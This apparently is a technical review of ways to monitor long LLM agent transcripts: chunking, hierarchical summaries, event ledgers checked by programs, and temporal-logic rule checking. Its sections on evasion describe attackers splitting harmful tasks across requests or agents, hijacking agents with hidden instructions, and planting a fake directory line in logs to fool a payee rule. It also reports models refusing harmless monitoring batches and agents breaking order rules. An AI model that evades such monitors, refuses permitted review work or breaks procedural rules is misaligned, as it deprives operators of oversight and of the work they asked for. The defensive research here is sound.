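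One study tested five models from 2024 on inputs of 128,000 tokens, cut into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Chunk size made little difference when the task was to look up a single value. Chunking worked better than a single call for finding the k-th largest or smallest number, answering questions and summarizing. It worked badly when the models had to name a masked character in a script, because the clues were spread across many scenes.

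The best chunk size for question answering and summarizing was between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the model. Testing each size on ten documents was enough to find the best one or one nearly as good. Newer models can probably handle larger chunks, but an operator could still choose a size this way, provided the test transcripts include violations that cross chunk boundaries.

### How much the monitors must tell one another

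*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) proves how much communication different tasks need. In the paper's model, w copies of a transformer each read an equal, contiguous share of N events. The copies can reason in writing and send each other one-token messages. Depth is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, so it measures elapsed time. Each attention head selects a single position, as in the theorem by Amiri and colleagues.

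| Task | Example | Messages | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find the entry for a given invoice number | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking | Follow the administrator credential | Proportional to w | About N/w + log w |
| A chain of k references | Trace an uploaded archive to its source | Proportional to k | About k |

For recall, each monitor uses attention to look for the invoice number in its own chunk. Only one finds it, and that monitor sends the answer to a coordinator. More monitors can therefore cover a longer transcript without more messages or time. The proof assumes that exactly one entry matches, which makes the task simpler than finding any action that might be harmful.

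To track state across N events, each of w monitors works out the combined effect of its own share, which takes N/w steps. The monitors then combine their results in pairs, which takes about log₂ w rounds. With 10,000 events and 100 monitors, that is 100 steps and 7 rounds, instead of 10,000 steps for a single monitor.

For toggles and swaps, this is close to the best possible. Every chunk can change the final state, so the number of messages has to grow with the number of monitors. A single transformer can simulate all the monitors by taking their turns one at a time, writing about as many tokens as they do together. Amiri and colleagues proved that a single transformer needs a number of tokens proportional to N to compute parity, so the monitors together must write that many as well. At least one of the w monitors must therefore write on the order of N/w tokens, which limits how fast the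 group can finish.

The simulation also means that, in this model, one monitor with enough written reasoning could do any check that the group can. Chunking's benefits are speed and shorter inputs, but the theory covers only speed because its transformers don't get worse on long texts.

Running more monitors on the whole transcript and taking a vote is a poor substitute for splitting it. If each monitor writes only about log N tokens, the number of monitors needed to compute parity without error grows almost exponentially with a power of N.

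**Chains of references.** The coordinator queries all the monitors for the source of archive.zip. The monitor whose chunk contains the relevant event returns "export.csv", and the coordinator then sends a query about that file. A chain of k references takes k rounds, and adding monitors doesn't help if the links alternate between two chunks. The proof uses a known result about two people who hold alternate steps in a sequence of k permutations of five objects. They have to exchange a number of bits proportional to k to find the combined permutation.

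An agent transcript is easier than this worst case because each file comes from an earlier event. A trace backward from the upload therefore enters each chunk at most once. The monitors can work from the last chunk to the first, passing along the name of the file they are tracing. This takes at most w rounds, even if the agent renamed the file hundreds of times. If an archive combines several files, the monitors have to pass along several names.

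### Tests of these methods

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the methods on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The baseline was always a vote among eight copies of the model that each read the whole input.

To test recall, the researchers had the smaller model find one sentence in documents of 10,000 to 100,000 words. They tried 121 combinations of document length and sentence position, ten times each. The vote was less than perfectly accurate in 14 combinations and scored zero in several of them. With 2,000-word chunks, accuracy was perfect in all but two combinations and never below 70%.

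The parity tests used strings of 16 to 512 bits. A tree of calls, each combining four results, did better than the vote, and its lead tended to grow with string length. Sending every chunk's result to one coordinator also worked better than the vote, but not as well as the tree. On chains of 4 to 20 references, asking for one link at a time generally beat the vote, most clearly with 500 facts and many links. With four links, the vote sometimes won, perhaps because each round of questions adds a chance of error.

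The models tested are older, and the researchers left out reasoning models because such models don't reliably follow a prescribed method. The tests are evidence that the methods work in practice, but weaker evidence of how much a current monitor would gain from them.

The paper also calculates how errors build up in a parity tree. If each call combines k values, a tree over N values needs M = (N − 1)/(k − 1) calls. If each call is wrong with independent probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability

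(1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴹ)/2.

With 1,024 toggles and an error rate of 0.1% per call, combining 4 values at a time takes 341 calls and gives the wrong answer 25% of the time. Combining 32 at a time takes 33 calls and gives the wrong answer 3% of the time. Larger calls are therefore better as long as the model stays accurate on them.

### The login protocol in two chunks

A monitor that starts in the middle of a transcript can't determine whether the account is logged in, locked or one failure from locking. It can still output a table that gives the final state for every possible starting state. There are six states if we count "rule broken" as one.

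The table below does this for the two logs used earlier, each cut after its third event. The first log is a successful login, a logout and four failed logins. The second is two failed logins, a successful login, a logout and two more failed logins. We assume that a login attempt changes nothing if the agent is already logged in.

| State at the start of the chunk | First log, events 1–3 | First log, events 4–6 | Second log, events 1–3 | Second log, events 4–6 |
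|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged in | One failure | Logged in | Logged in | Two failures |
| No failures | One failure | Locked | Logged in | Two failures |
| One failure | One failure | Rule broken | Rule broken | Two failures |
| Two failures | One failure | Rule broken | Rule broken | Two failures |
| Locked | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |
| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

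The coordinator combines two tables by looking up a starting state in the first and using the result as the starting state for the second. The account starts with no failures. In the first log, the first half ends with one failure, and from there the second half leads to a violation. In the second log, the first half ends with the agent logged in, and the second half then ends with two failures and no violation.

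Doing this for all six starting states gives a single table for both chunks, so the coordinator can keep combining tables in pairs. Each of the six starting states can lead to any of six final states, so there are at most 6⁶ = 46,656 possible tables, and each fits in 16 bits however long the chunk is. Since a broken rule stays broken, the last row is the same in every table, and 13 bits are enough.

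Filling in the table is harder, because the monitor has to follow the events from five starting states instead of one. This could take five times as much writing, but it usually takes less, because a logout puts every unlocked account in the same state and the monitor can follow those rows together after that. Once the coordinator has the true starting state of each chunk, it can send the chunk with the violation back to a monitor to find the exact event.

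There is little evidence on how well language models fill in such tables. The parity test covers the simplest case, where a chunk either reverses the state or leaves it alone. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested swaps among five objects, and their tree did best there too, though accuracy fell as the number of swaps rose. But each call's prompt included the positions from the previous call, so no call had to work from an unknown starting state.

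### How much a summary must hold

If the monitors read the chunks in order, each one can pass notes to the next. By a standard argument, two histories must produce different notes if some later event would be a violation after one and allowed after the other. Otherwise, the next monitor would see the same notes and the same event in both cases, give the same verdict, and be wrong in one of them. The notes must therefore be large enough to distinguish all such histories.

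Under a spending limit of $9,000, an agent that has paid $3,100 may pay another $5,900, but one that has paid $3,200 may not. The notes must therefore distinguish these two totals and, by the same reasoning, every other pair of totals up to $9,000. If the amounts are whole dollars, this takes 14 bits, which the notes can store as a single number.

Checking a ban on paying any invoice twice requires far more information in the notes. They must record exactly which invoices have been paid, because a later payment is a violation only if that invoice was paid before. With 10,000 possible invoice numbers, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of paid invoices, so the notes need up to 10,000 bits, one for each number.

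| What the monitor has to know | Notes, if it reads the chunks in order | Report from a chunk read separately |
|---|---|---|
| Number of emails, up to a limit of 20 | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| Dollars paid to one supplier, up to $9,000 | 14 bits | 14 bits |
| Login state | 3 bits | At most 13 bits |
| Which of five accounts has the credential | 3 bits | 7 bits |
| Which recipients the agent has emailed, with a limit of 10 out of 10,000 | About 110 bits | About 110 bits |
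| Which of 10,000 invoices the agent has paid | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Dollars paid to each of 1,000 suppliers, up to $9,000 each | About 13,000 bits | About 13,000 bits |

A low limit keeps the notes short. If the agent may email at most ten people, the notes never need more than ten names, because the eleventh is already a violation.

These minimums hold for any monitor, however capable, and for ordinary programs too. They also apply to compaction, so an agent's summary of its own history can make a rule impossible to check from then on. The only way to avoid them is to let the monitor reread the original transcript.

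Approximate counting saves little memory on the rules that need only one number. Storing a total to within 10% takes about 7 bits instead of 14, but the monitor can then no longer reliably distinguish $9,300 from $9,000. Approximation saves much more memory when counting different recipients. HyperLogLog, a standard method, estimates the number of different names to within about 9% using 640 bits, without storing the names. That would be accurate enough to detect that an agent has emailed thousands of people instead of dozens. It can't determine whether a particular invoice has been paid, and only a program could run it reliably.

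### Sequential, hierarchical and overlapping designs

The table gives the compute that several designs use on an 800,000-token transcript, with 40,000-token chunks and 500-token notes or reports. It excludes the instructions repeated in every call.

| Design | Calls | Tokens read | Rounds, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call on the whole transcript | 1 | 800,000 | 1 |
| Separate chunks, verdicts only | 20 | 800,000 | 1 |
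| Chunks that overlap by 4,000 tokens, verdicts only | 23 | 888,000 | 1 |
| Sequential, with notes passed along | 20 | 809,500 | 20 |
| Hierarchical, with one coordinator | 21 | 810,000 | 2 |
| Hierarchical, merging reports in pairs | 39 | 819,000 | 6 |
| Summary first, then a second reading of each chunk | 41 | 1,620,000 | 3 |

All of these are far cheaper than 20 checks on growing prefixes, which read 8.4 million tokens.

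When the chunks are processed in sequence, each call receives the state at the start of its chunk, so the notes can be short. But the calls can't run in parallel, and with 20 chunks, a fact from the first chunk has to pass through 19 handovers to reach the last call. If each handover loses it 1% of the time, it reaches the last call 83% of the time. In a tree that merges reports in pairs, the same fact passes through at most five merges, so at the same loss rate it reaches the final report at least 95% of the time.

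**Hierarchical merging** combines reports in several stages, because the input to a single coordinator can become too long. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which longer messages preserve more information but require more compute, and one reader can take in fewer of them. A coordinator that stays accurate up to 40,000 tokens can read 80 reports of 500 tokens but only 8 of 5,000. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues recommend hierarchical merging for this reason.

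Anthropic has monitored agents that operate a computer by summarizing their interactions in two stages. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) explains that a button click may be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and that a harm score for each interaction can't distinguish the two. The system first reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. A second model call reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It cites the interactions behind its conclusions so that a person can check the originals.

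Human reviewers judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to determine harm, and 98% complete enough. These figures suggest that the summaries can help detect a click farm, but not that they preserve exact amounts. Recording which of 10,000 invoices were paid can take 10,000 bits, while a 300-token summary with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can hold at most about 5,000. Sumers and colleagues don't report how many violations the whole system catches.

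An overlap of 4,000 tokens between consecutive chunks ensures that any group of events within 4,000 tokens of each other appears together in at least one chunk. It doesn't help when three payments are hundreds of steps apart. In tests by Xu and colleagues, an overlap of 1,000 tokens gave mixed and mostly marginal results. Overlap can also create false violations through double counting. If the agent makes two payments of $3,100 and one falls in the overlap, adding up the reports gives $9,300 instead of $6,200. Each call should therefore use the overlap for context and count only the events in its own part of the transcript.

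Choosing better places to cut may help more. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that cuts at fixed lengths can separate an action from its result. For example, one chunk might end with a login attempt and the next begin with its error message, so neither call can count the failure. The paper's system looks for a safe place to cut and cuts at the maximum length only if it finds none.

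*TRACE* (2026) describes a system that summarizes the whole transcript and then rereads the original with the summary at hand. In one of its examples, no single passage is unsafe, but together they form an advertising campaign that exaggerates a product's benefits. A second reading helps when an early event looks important only in light of a later one, but it still depends on what the summary includes. If the summary omits the first two payments, the call that rereads the third lacks the context to detect a problem.

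### How much context is worth

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how much worse a monitor performs when it judges each piece of a task alone. In the test, a user splits a harmful task into 3 to 13 harmless-looking requests. For example, one user asks an agent to draft a security email to a company's employees, create an email account, send the message, save the replies and log in with the passwords they contain.

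At a false positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks, while one that also read everything before it caught 96%. The first is an extreme form of chunking, with one message per chunk and no notes. It probably caught as many as it did because some steps, such as collecting passwords, look harmful on their own. Notes or summaries would have to recover roughly the difference between the two rates. However, the transcripts are synthetic and fairly short, so the monitor with the full history didn't face the problems of very long inputs.

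More context did not always help. When the harmful instruction came from a compromised tool instead of the user, a monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation could hardly tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones, in which the agent received the same instruction but refused it. A monitor with the same context that judged only the agent's current action caught nearly all the attacks. A call that reads one chunk therefore needs instructions on what to judge as well as the earlier context.

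Summaries can also make a monitor too suspicious. Pramod and colleagues tried a design in which one call read and summarized the untrusted text and a second call gave the verdict. About a quarter of the clean transcripts in the split-task test received the highest possible score, so no threshold could bring the false positive rate below 10%. According to a follow-up check, the main cause was that the first call's summary primed the second call. When the first call quoted passages instead, the monitor caught 93% of the harmful tasks with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

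All these designs require the operator to know which chunks belong together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that one monitor caught nearly every harmful task split into successive steps, but only 20% of tasks when the attacker spread the steps across separate agents in different user accounts.

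## Extracting events and checking them with code

A short program can accurately count emails, add up payments or track a login state through a log of any length, but only if the emails, payments and logins have already been identified. An operator can therefore have a language model or the agent's own software turn the transcript into a ledger, a short list of relevant events in a fixed format, such as "payment, supplier 14, $3,100". A program then applies the rule to the ledger. This leaves the exact calculation to code, which helps because the models in Guo and colleagues' swap tests did far better when they could call an exact solver.

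### From transcript to verdict

If the agent pays suppliers through a dedicated tool, the software that runs the tool can write the ledger entry itself, copying the supplier and amount from the call. Parsing tool-call logs is fast and nearly exact. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) parsed 104 MB of coding-agent logs in 0.4 seconds. On its full set of logs, it matched 3,669 of 3,671 tool calls and results, and the two exceptions came at the end of a file.

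When the agent acts through shell commands or free text, a payment can take many forms, so a model has to extract the events. Each call lists the events in its own chunk, and the program joins the lists in order. Chunking works well here because extraction doesn't depend on whether the account was already locked when the chunk began, so the monitors don't need to fill in tables of possible starting states.

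For the login protocol, the program is a finite automaton, a table that gives the next state for every state and event.

| Current state | Read | Write | Login succeeds | Login fails | Logout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged in | Logged in | Logged in | Logged in | Logged in | No failures |
| No failures | No failures | Rule broken | Logged in | One failure | No failures |
| One failure | One failure | Rule broken | Logged in | Two failures | No failures |
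| Two failures | Two failures | Rule broken | Logged in | Locked | No failures |
| Locked | Locked | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Locked |
| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

The program starts at "no failures", looks up one cell per event, and reports a violation when it reaches "rule broken".

The spending limit needs a running total for each supplier:

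```
total[supplier] = 0 for every supplier
for each event, in order:
    if it is a completed payment with a new payment ID:
        total[supplier] = total[supplier] + amount
        if total[supplier] > 9000 and no recorded approval covers it:
            report a violation
```

Three payments of $3,100 bring the running total to $3,100, $6,200 and then $9,300, so the program reports the third. Three payments of $3,000 total exactly $9,000, so they pass. The payment ID keeps the program from counting twice a payment that appears in both the original tool result and a later status check.

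### What a program can decide from an unfinished record

Runtime verification is the study of how to check a system's record against a formal rule, often while the system is still running. A basic idea in the field is the bad prefix, a beginning of a record that violates the rule however the record continues. For example, once an agent has paid a supplier $9,300 without approval, nothing it does later makes the record comply. A rule is a safety property if every record that violates it has a bad prefix. The spending limit and the login protocol are safety properties, so a program can report a violation at the event that causes it. It can't confirm compliance until the session ends, because the next payment might exceed the limit.

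Other rules have no bad prefix. If the agent must eventually send a confirmation after each refund, a missing confirmation might still come. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) therefore uses three verdicts: satisfied, violated, and neither yet. In a process with no end, such as a company's accounts, the verdict on the rule that every invoice must eventually be paid is always "neither yet", because an unpaid invoice may still be paid and a new one may still arrive.

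A monitor that reads finished transcripts can check a rule with no deadline, such as "confirm every refund", because the end of the session settles whether it was met. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) therefore leaves such rules until the run is over. An operator who wants an earlier answer can add a deadline. The rule "confirm within ten actions" has a bad prefix, a refund followed by ten actions with no confirmation, which shows a violation before the session ends.

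Researchers usually write these rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at some earlier point" to ordinary logic. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, it has become the dominant language for specifying what LLM agents may do. The rule that the agent must have approval before it deletes anything becomes

□(delete → ◆approved),

where □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". Software can compile any formula in the version for finite records, called LTLf, into an automaton like the one above.

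LTLf can express the write-once and overwrite levels of state tracking but nothing harder. It covers the login protocol but not the dry-run toggle, for which a programmer has to write the two-state automaton directly. LTLf also can't compute totals. These need a richer language because basic temporal logic has no numeric aggregation, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, avoid this limit by keeping the totals outside the automaton. Ordinary code updates the total, and the automaton receives only the result of a check, such as whether the total is above $9,000.

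### Tests on LLM agents

Alamdari and colleagues tested whether models are better at labeling events in a log than at judging the log directly. They had LLM agents deliver packages, cook in a text game and take measurements in a simulated laboratory, all under rules about the order of events. Some models judged the logs themselves, while others only labeled the events at each step, and a program then decided whether the agent had followed the rules. Even small models used as labelers beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels didn't reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events and not just with recognizing them.

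The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the researchers produced the answer key by running the same program on perfect labels. A judge that read an English rule differently from the formula would lose points.

A second experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers generated logs of random observations and asked models whether one event ever followed another, with the two events 1 to 1,000 steps apart. Smaller models started to fail at a distance of about 10 steps, and their accuracy fell to near chance. Frontier models did well on this rule, but they also got worse with distance on a rule with 16 alternative sequences of events. The models had no tools, and a program given correct labels makes no mistakes on this task.

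Results on real benchmarks depend heavily on who writes the rules. R-Judge is a set of 571 agent records, 301 of them unsafe. Xiao and colleagues had a model write rules based on the benchmark's own list of risks, and their checker caught 87% of the unsafe records. Its precision of 97% implies that it flagged about 3% of the safe ones. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five general rules on the same records. These rules, which require approval before any deletion, payment, export or similar risky action, caught only 24% of the unsafe records and flagged 16% of the safe ones. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues say the low figure reflects the limit of checking a record's structure, but Xiao and colleagues' result suggests that much of the shortfall came from the rules. An operator who writes rules for a new kind of agent,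 without a list of the risks it will face, can probably expect results between these two.

Missing data also limited the general rules. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, they flagged 70% of the successful attacks and 29% of the harmless runs. None of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval, so the rules flagged every action they classed as risky, just as a keyword filter would have.

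Kekatos and colleagues then tried a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee had not appeared earlier in the account data. In the banking tasks, this cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also lowered detection from 79% to 70%. An attacker who could plant one line in the log, formatted like a directory entry, defeated the rule in 94% of the runs it had flagged. When they counted only payees returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, the attack stopped working and detection did not fall.

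Several systems use the same kind of check to block actions before they happen. Xiao and colleagues tested theirs on customer-service tasks with written procedures. With no safeguard, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks and correctly stopped short on 32% of the forbidden ones. With the program checking each call, it completed 90% and stopped short on 98%. A language model in the same role also reached 98% on forbidden tasks, but it blocked so many calls that the agent completed only 24% of the permitted ones.

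In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Without the checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the rules in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 84%. With it, both reached 100% and completed slightly more tasks. A checker that blocks every violation of its own formulas will score 100% against those formulas, so the figures without the checker are more informative, and they show that capable agents often break simple rules about order.

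When Elkoussy and Perez blocked violating calls and warned the agent, compliance improved for five of seven models but fell slightly for two strong ones.

These tests mostly concern order. The best evidence on adding comes from Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who had an agent follow a chain of 120 files and report the sum of the numbers in them. The agent succeeded in 8 of 30 runs when it had its whole history in view, and in all 30 when a program kept a running total. It did equally well when told to write its own running total at each step. In an earlier version, the agent failed five runs even though the program's total was correct every time, because it added the latest number to a total that already included it. The program should therefore also compare the total with the limit and return the verdict, instead of returning a number to a model.

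### Paranoid Monitors

*Paranoid Monitors*, a workshop paper from Carnegie Mellon University, is the most direct test of ledgers for monitoring. In its transcripts, an agent reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends, then pays them. The researchers inserted four types of violation and wrote a separate extraction prompt for each.

| Violation | Example | What the extraction prompt asks for |
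|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The agent pays an address with "thompson" misspelled as "thompsom" | The task, the exact recipient, and pass or fail |
| Tracking | The user asks the agent to pay the Logistics Lead, whom a file identifies as Jake, but it pays Olivia | The role, the person it refers to, the actual recipient, and pass or fail |
| Split payments | The agent makes three payments of $3,100 instead of one prohibited payment of $9,500 | The category, the number of matching actions, and a list of recipients and amounts |
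| Constraints | The user allows payments only for a resort, but the agent spends $500 from the dining budget | The restriction, what the agent did, and pass or fail |

The transcripts fall into six length ranges, five spanning 10,000 tokens each, up to 50,000, and one for anything longer. The violation comes at the beginning, middle or end, with 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position. Every violating transcript has a harmless counterpart.

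The standard monitor read the whole transcript and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 5. In the ledger version, one call read the transcript and filled in the ledger, and a second call scored the ledger alone. The measure was the gap between the average score for violating transcripts and the average for harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the standard prompt, this gap shrank to almost nothing beyond 50,000 tokens. With the ledger, it stayed above 1.5 points for most violation types. The decline with length was steepest for retrieval and split payments. The standard monitor had trouble with tracking and constraints at every length.

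The paper tested seven models from the Claude 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families. The ledger helped all seven with constraints at the longest range, but the weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations.

Split payments were a weak point for both methods. Haiku 4.5 with the standard prompt refused to assess any of these transcripts up to 40,000 tokens and 80% to 87% of the longer ones, apparently because it treated the request as one for help with money laundering. The neutral wording of the ledger prompt prevented the refusals, but the second call sometimes found nothing wrong with a plain list of payments and gave it a low score. This is unsurprising, because the split-payment ledger contains no pass or fail and neither prompt states a spending limit. A program given the limit could have detected the violation by adding three numbers.

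The results don't show that separating extraction from judgment caused the improvement. Each ledger prompt specified the kind of violation to look for, while the standard prompt covered only suspicious behavior and instructed the model not to treat actions without explicit authorization as suspicious. Three of the four ledger prompts also requested a verdict in the first call, so the model was already judging the full transcript. A better control would be to give the model the full transcript and the same specific question in a single call.

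The split-payment test is also easier than verifying a limit. The researchers made the harmless versions by removing the inserted payments, so a monitor could succeed just by detecting repeated payments, without distinguishing three payments of $3,100 from three of $3,000.

### Letting the model write the program

A ledger needs a prompt for each rule. It is more flexible to let a model decide how to search the transcript and write code to do it. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only basic facts about the input, such as its length and how it begins. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and, if needed, sends pieces to other model calls. The results stay in variables, and the main model gets only a shortened version of anything the code prints. *Language Model Harnesses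 can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes a setup that limits this printed output to 20,000 characters for each block of code.

The table shows GPT-5's scores out of 100 and its average costs per question. OOLONG, by Bertsch and colleagues, tests classifying and counting. OOLONG-Pairs is a variant that requires listing all pairs of entries that meet some condition. BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions whose answers draw on several of 1,000 documents.

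| Method | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads everything | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) | Input too long |
| Code only | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 88.0 ($0.44) |
| Code that can call a model | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| The same, with calls nested up to three deep | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) | 92.0 ($0.51) |

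Code alone made GPT-5 worse on OOLONG. Without model calls, the program has to classify texts by keywords, which works poorly. This may also be why the simple search agent that Bertsch and colleagues tested did worse than GPT-5 reading the text directly. The gain is largest on the pairs task, the one most like looking for an invoice paid twice, though some of it comes from the program being able to assemble long lists of answers.

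A score of 56 on totals is still far too low to verify a spending limit. Costs also vary a lot. The standard deviation for OOLONG was $0.85, about twice the average cost, because some runs continued after running into trouble. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, allowing a second level of calls lowered the OOLONG score from 48 to 26. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to coding errors that spread through the nested calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found redundant calls, broken output formats and very high token use.

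The approach may carry over to longer inputs better than direct reading, because each call can stay short. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work this way on inputs of 64,000 tokens with two target passages, and the skill carried over to inputs of a million tokens with eight passages.

If a rule applies to every transcript, an operator would do better to write and test the program once, because a model that writes new code each time can introduce new bugs. Model-written code makes more sense for investigating a transcript that another check has already flagged.

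### Where the errors go

The checking step is practically free of errors, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from mistakes in the ledger or the rule. Kekatos and colleagues used three existing checkers to apply their rules to 483 recorded attacks, and all three flagged the same 347.

Suppose an extractor finds each event with 99% probability, independently, and never invents one. It will find all of 100 events only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For a 99% chance of a complete ledger, it would have to find each event with 99.99% probability. How much a missing event matters depends on the rule being checked.

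| Rule | Case with 100 events | Chance of the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, just exceeded | 100 emails, limit of 99 | 37% |
| Threshold, exceeded by five | 100 emails, limit of 95 | 99.7% |
| Last write | 100 firewall commands, alternately off and on, then one download | 99% |
| Parity | 100 dry-run toggles | 57% |

For a threshold rule, missed events only lower the count, so they can hide a violation but never create one. Misses affect the other two rules much as slips in written reasoning do. The 57% for parity comes from the same formula, which here is (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2.

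In the login protocol, missed events can also cause false alarms. If the extractor misses a successful login, the next write looks like a violation. A clean session with ten logins, each followed by a write and a logout, has a 10% chance of at least one such false alarm, which is far too high when violations are rare.

Real extraction errors can add events as well as remove them, and they aren't independent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's system once counted a value twice because the agent had reread a file. In another case, a model reported a number that wasn't in the log. Refusing a batch can remove many events at once. A frontier model used as the extractor refused about 37 of 85 batches of harmless machine output, while a smaller model refused none.

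Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into types by keyword and at first treated "ack" as a sign of approval, which also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. Even with better keywords, the sorting had 90% precision and 84% recall on 54 hand-labeled tool names. A larger model may not help. On Alamdari and colleagues' package-delivery logs, all six labelers, from a 7-billion-parameter model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right only 77% to 79% of the time, although most reached 98% or 99% in the other two settings.

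An operator can limit the effect of extraction errors by having the extractor mark doubtful events instead of dropping them. The program then computes the verdict with and without them. If the unmarked payments alone exceed $9,000, or if all the payments together stay below it, the doubtful ones don't change the verdict. Otherwise, someone has to look at them. This works well for thresholds, but a single doubtful toggle leaves a parity check undecided.

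### What code cannot settle

The spending program checks whether a recorded approval covers the payment. Code can check that an approval exists, that it came before the payment, and that it names the same supplier and amount. It can't determine whether the person understood what they were approving, whether they had the authority to approve it, or whether "sounds good" was a reply to the proposed payment or to something else in the same message.

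Kekatos and colleagues propose a log format with twelve fields per event, including an approval ID, the source of the data, and the state before and after. The two state fields make state-dependent rules easier to check. But the approval field stays empty if the agent never asks for approval. Each AgentDojo run contains one user message, at the start, so nobody has a chance to approve a specific action. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that require confirmation, 52.5% of runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything.

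Similar questions come up whenever a rule depends on meaning. For example, two supplier names may belong to one company, and totaling each name separately would miss a payment split between them. Xiao and colleagues report that the unsafe R-Judge records they missed were unsafe because of what the text meant, not because of a forbidden sequence of actions.

Code also applies a rule exactly as written, even when the rule's author wouldn't care about the violation. In another test, Xiao and colleagues checked customer-service runs against 37 policy rules. One rule forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97% to 99% of the runs that otherwise ended correctly. Counting all of these as violations would make the serious ones hard for an operator to find.

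To help check authorization, the program can pick out the payment that crossed the limit and the messages that might have approved it. A model or a person still has to interpret them, but only reads a few lines instead of 800,000 tokens.
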